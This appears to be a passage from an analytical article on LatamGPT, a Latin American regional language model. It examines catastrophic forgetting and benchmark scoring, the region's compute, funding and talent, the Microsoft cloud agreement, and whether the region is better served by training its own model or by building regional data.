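Forgetting can happen because a model has no separate place to store new knowledge. Training on a Peruvian court ruling adjusts the same parameters that help the model solve equations. Pretraining reduces the average error on whatever text the model is currently learning from, so nothing protects its algebra if the new corpus contains no algebra. Developers can add some of the old kind of text back in, which engineers call memory replay. If r is the share of old text, training then minimises

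L = (1 − r) × (error on regional text) + r × (error on old text)

A larger r preserves more of the old abilities but leaves less room for new knowledge. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, has a similar trade-off.

Other regional projects take similar precautions. The training data for *Latxa* (2024), the Basque version of Llama 2, included 500,000 random English documents. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on a model for Southeast Asia, describes a 150-billion-token training mixture that includes code and reasoning problems, partly to preserve the starting model's general abilities.

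LatamGPT's developers knew about the problem. Florez's slides show accuracy on MMLU falling from 73% to 63% under the heading "Catastrophic Forgetting". They then compare several learning rates, two of them combined with replay of scientific and mathematical text. The comparison suggests that the drop occurred in an early run and that the team tried to fix it, but the slides don't establish how much forgetting occurred in the final version. A learning rate kept low to limit forgetting might also help explain why the gain on CHOCLO was so small.

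Araujo also argues that the loss came from forgetting during continued pretraining, because fine-tuning should have raised LatamGPT's score. Meta's own fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score from 79.3 to 83.6. But that was a large operation by an experienced team, and a smaller effort could easily have lowered the score.

Another possible cause is that LatamGPT doesn't always give its answers in the required format. Araujo scored MMLU-ProX by exact match, which gives no credit for a correct answer that the scoring program can't recognise. The February version of LatamGPT followed the format of another multiple-choice test 73% of the time. If the released version were as good as Llama at choosing the right answer but gave a recognisable answer 75% as often, it would score about 46 on MMLU-ProX, almost exactly its actual score.

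HeadQA, the only general test on which LatamGPT matched Llama, offers some support for this explanation. The software Araujo used normally scores HeadQA by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On the other three general tests, the model had to write an answer that a program could read. However, HeadQA also covers a different subject, and a model could lose mathematical ability while keeping its medical knowledge.

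Counting how many of LatamGPT's answers the scoring program couldn't read would help distinguish between these explanations, and Araujo could do this from the existing results. It would also help to test the model after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning, but CENIA hasn't made that version public. In late July, the Latam-GPT page on Hugging Face listed only the finished model and a small program for rating text.

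Forgetting also wouldn't explain why LatamGPT is so far behind Gemma and Qwen. Llama, the model it was built on, trails Gemma by 21 points on MMLU-ProX, mainly because it dates from 2024. Even with no forgetting, LatamGPT could still have been well behind newer models half its size.

### Chips, money and researchers

CENIA and CEPAL publish the ILIA index every year to compare how prepared Latin American countries are for AI. It is the best regional source on the resources available for a project like LatamGPT, although CENIA has an interest in showing that the region needs more.

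The 2026 edition found 8.5 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train language models, per million people in Latin America. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reports that the average for Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore was 244.7, or 29 times as many. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs, and Mexico, the second most populous country, has about 2%.

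If 8.5 is the rate for the whole population, the region has about 5,600 of these chips, and the countries other than Brazil have about 700 in total. Training LatamGPT on 128 chips would have occupied almost a fifth of those 700 for weeks, and many of the 700 are probably older and slower than the chips the team rented. This shortage may help explain why the project, which was led from Chile, used Amazon's servers.

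Brazil has most of the region's high-performance computing capacity, but its exact share is unclear. Soto and colleagues put it at more than 90% for 2025. Yet they give 121,000 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico, which would make Brazil's share at most about 88%. The 2026 edition puts Brazil's share of processing capacity at 92%.

Funding is also scarce. Latin America produces 6.6% of the world's economic output but receives only 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to Soto and colleagues. TeleSemana reports that 85% of the 20 countries in the 2026 index have a national AI strategy, but El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) notes that only Brazil and Colombia, and not top-ranked Chile, have budgets to carry theirs out.

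The number of people trained in AI is growing, but they are concentrated in a few countries. Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers, and Brazil and Chile account for 82% of the region's authors at the main international conferences. The number of countries offering doctorates in AI rose from eight in the 2025 index to 14 in 2026. Graduates may leave, however, and Soto and colleagues report that the gap in AI talent between the region and the world average has widened since 2022.

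A released model still needs money, because somebody has to run it, fix it and replace it. On 30 October 2026, TeleSemana reported that Microsoft and CENIA had signed a two-year agreement that starts with $250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The credits expire in February 2027. They are worth about 70% of what Florez estimated continued pretraining would cost, and CENIA will also use them for the model's running costs. The agreement also includes technical help and case studies in education, health and public services.

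The agreement makes LatamGPT cheaper to maintain but increases its reliance on foreign companies. The project now depends on a Meta model, runs on Microsoft's cloud and used Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips for training. Microsoft would be the easiest to replace, because CENIA could move the weights to another provider. The project would still depend on Nvidia at almost any provider, and at Tarapacá, where the new centre is installing similar chips.

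### A regional model or regional data

The case for LatamGPT rests more on control and training people than on its test scores. Soto told Wired, in an interview quoted by Rivero, that Latin Americans can't wait for foreign companies to ask what they need. Soto fears that a foreign model helping to write a history lesson will use George Washington as its example. Florez asks who will decide which models become too expensive or disappear if the region only rents them. Governments have similar concerns. According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a ministerial conference organised by CEPAL in December aimed for the region to capture some of the value AI creates instead of merely using the technology.

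A ministry with its own copy of LatamGPT's weights has some control, because it can keep using the model if a company raises its prices, withdraws a model or blocks a country. A ministry with a copy of Gemma 4 has the same protection. For this kind of control, the region needs to be able to run and adapt open models, but it doesn't have to train its own.

Soto's case for training people is harder to rebut. Soto argues that studying language models without access to one is like studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Reading about continued pretraining is no substitute for coordinating more than a hundred chips and discovering that the model has lost ten points on MMLU. Rivero reports that the project has involved more than 200 collaborators and given hundreds of technologists practical experience. Many of them presumably worked on data or partnerships, since few people can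 work directly on a training run. The best test of Soto's argument would be how many learned to train large models and how many still work in the region, but nobody has published those figures. Brookings warns that the best researchers often leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

Araujo argues that the region should concentrate on data, because strong open models now appear every few weeks and good data stays useful longer. Developers can add regional facts to a model by fine-tuning it or by having it retrieve relevant documents while answering. Retrieval worked well for a small model on LatamQA and makes updating easier. If Peru changes a tax form, an editor can replace one document instead of retraining the model.

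Releasing only data also has weaknesses. Even an excellent corpus will change little in the chatbots most people use if large companies ignore it. Some partners may have agreed to help a public regional project but would refuse to let anyone copy their archives. A search program can supply facts, but it is less useful for teaching a model to write naturally in Honduran Spanish.

Building a shared model may also have made the data easier to collect. A national library has more reason to prepare its archive for a project with a launch date and a president's support than for a general appeal to share text. But if CENIA can't release the partners' text, other developers will benefit from it only through LatamGPT, and Araujo's strongest argument, that the corpus will outlast the model, won't apply.

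CENIA's leaders have replied to some of this criticism, though not to Araujo's scores. In July, Bove (2026) reported in *Inteligencia artificial* Durán's explanation of why CENIA isn't trying to compete with other initiatives. Soto calls LatamGPT an engine that others can use to build the car they need. For Soto, success in 2030 would mean that organisations had adopted the technology, for example in education, and that students were better prepared because their tools used familiar references.

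By that standard, use matters more than rankings, but there is little evidence of use so far. Soto and colleagues mention 15 projects to solve public problems in Chile that draw on LatamGPT "directly or indirectly", but don't say how many use it directly. Hugging Face showed 891 recent downloads in late July, though downloads are a weak measure of use. The model card also advises against using LatamGPT in education, health or justice without additional controls, so the public services it is meant to improve will need to test it carefully.

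SEA-LION's developers built version 4.8 on Nvidia's recent Nemotron 3 models, and CENIA could likewise continue pretraining a newer model on its existing corpus. With a model the size of Gemma 4 31B, this would take about 44% of the computing that LatamGPT needed. At Florez's prices, it would cost roughly $160,000, less than the value of Microsoft's credits. The team would still have to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned, and pay for fine-tuning and tests. But it would start from a model that already scores 37 points higher than LatamGPT on MMLU-ProX, and the researchers would gain the same kind of experience.
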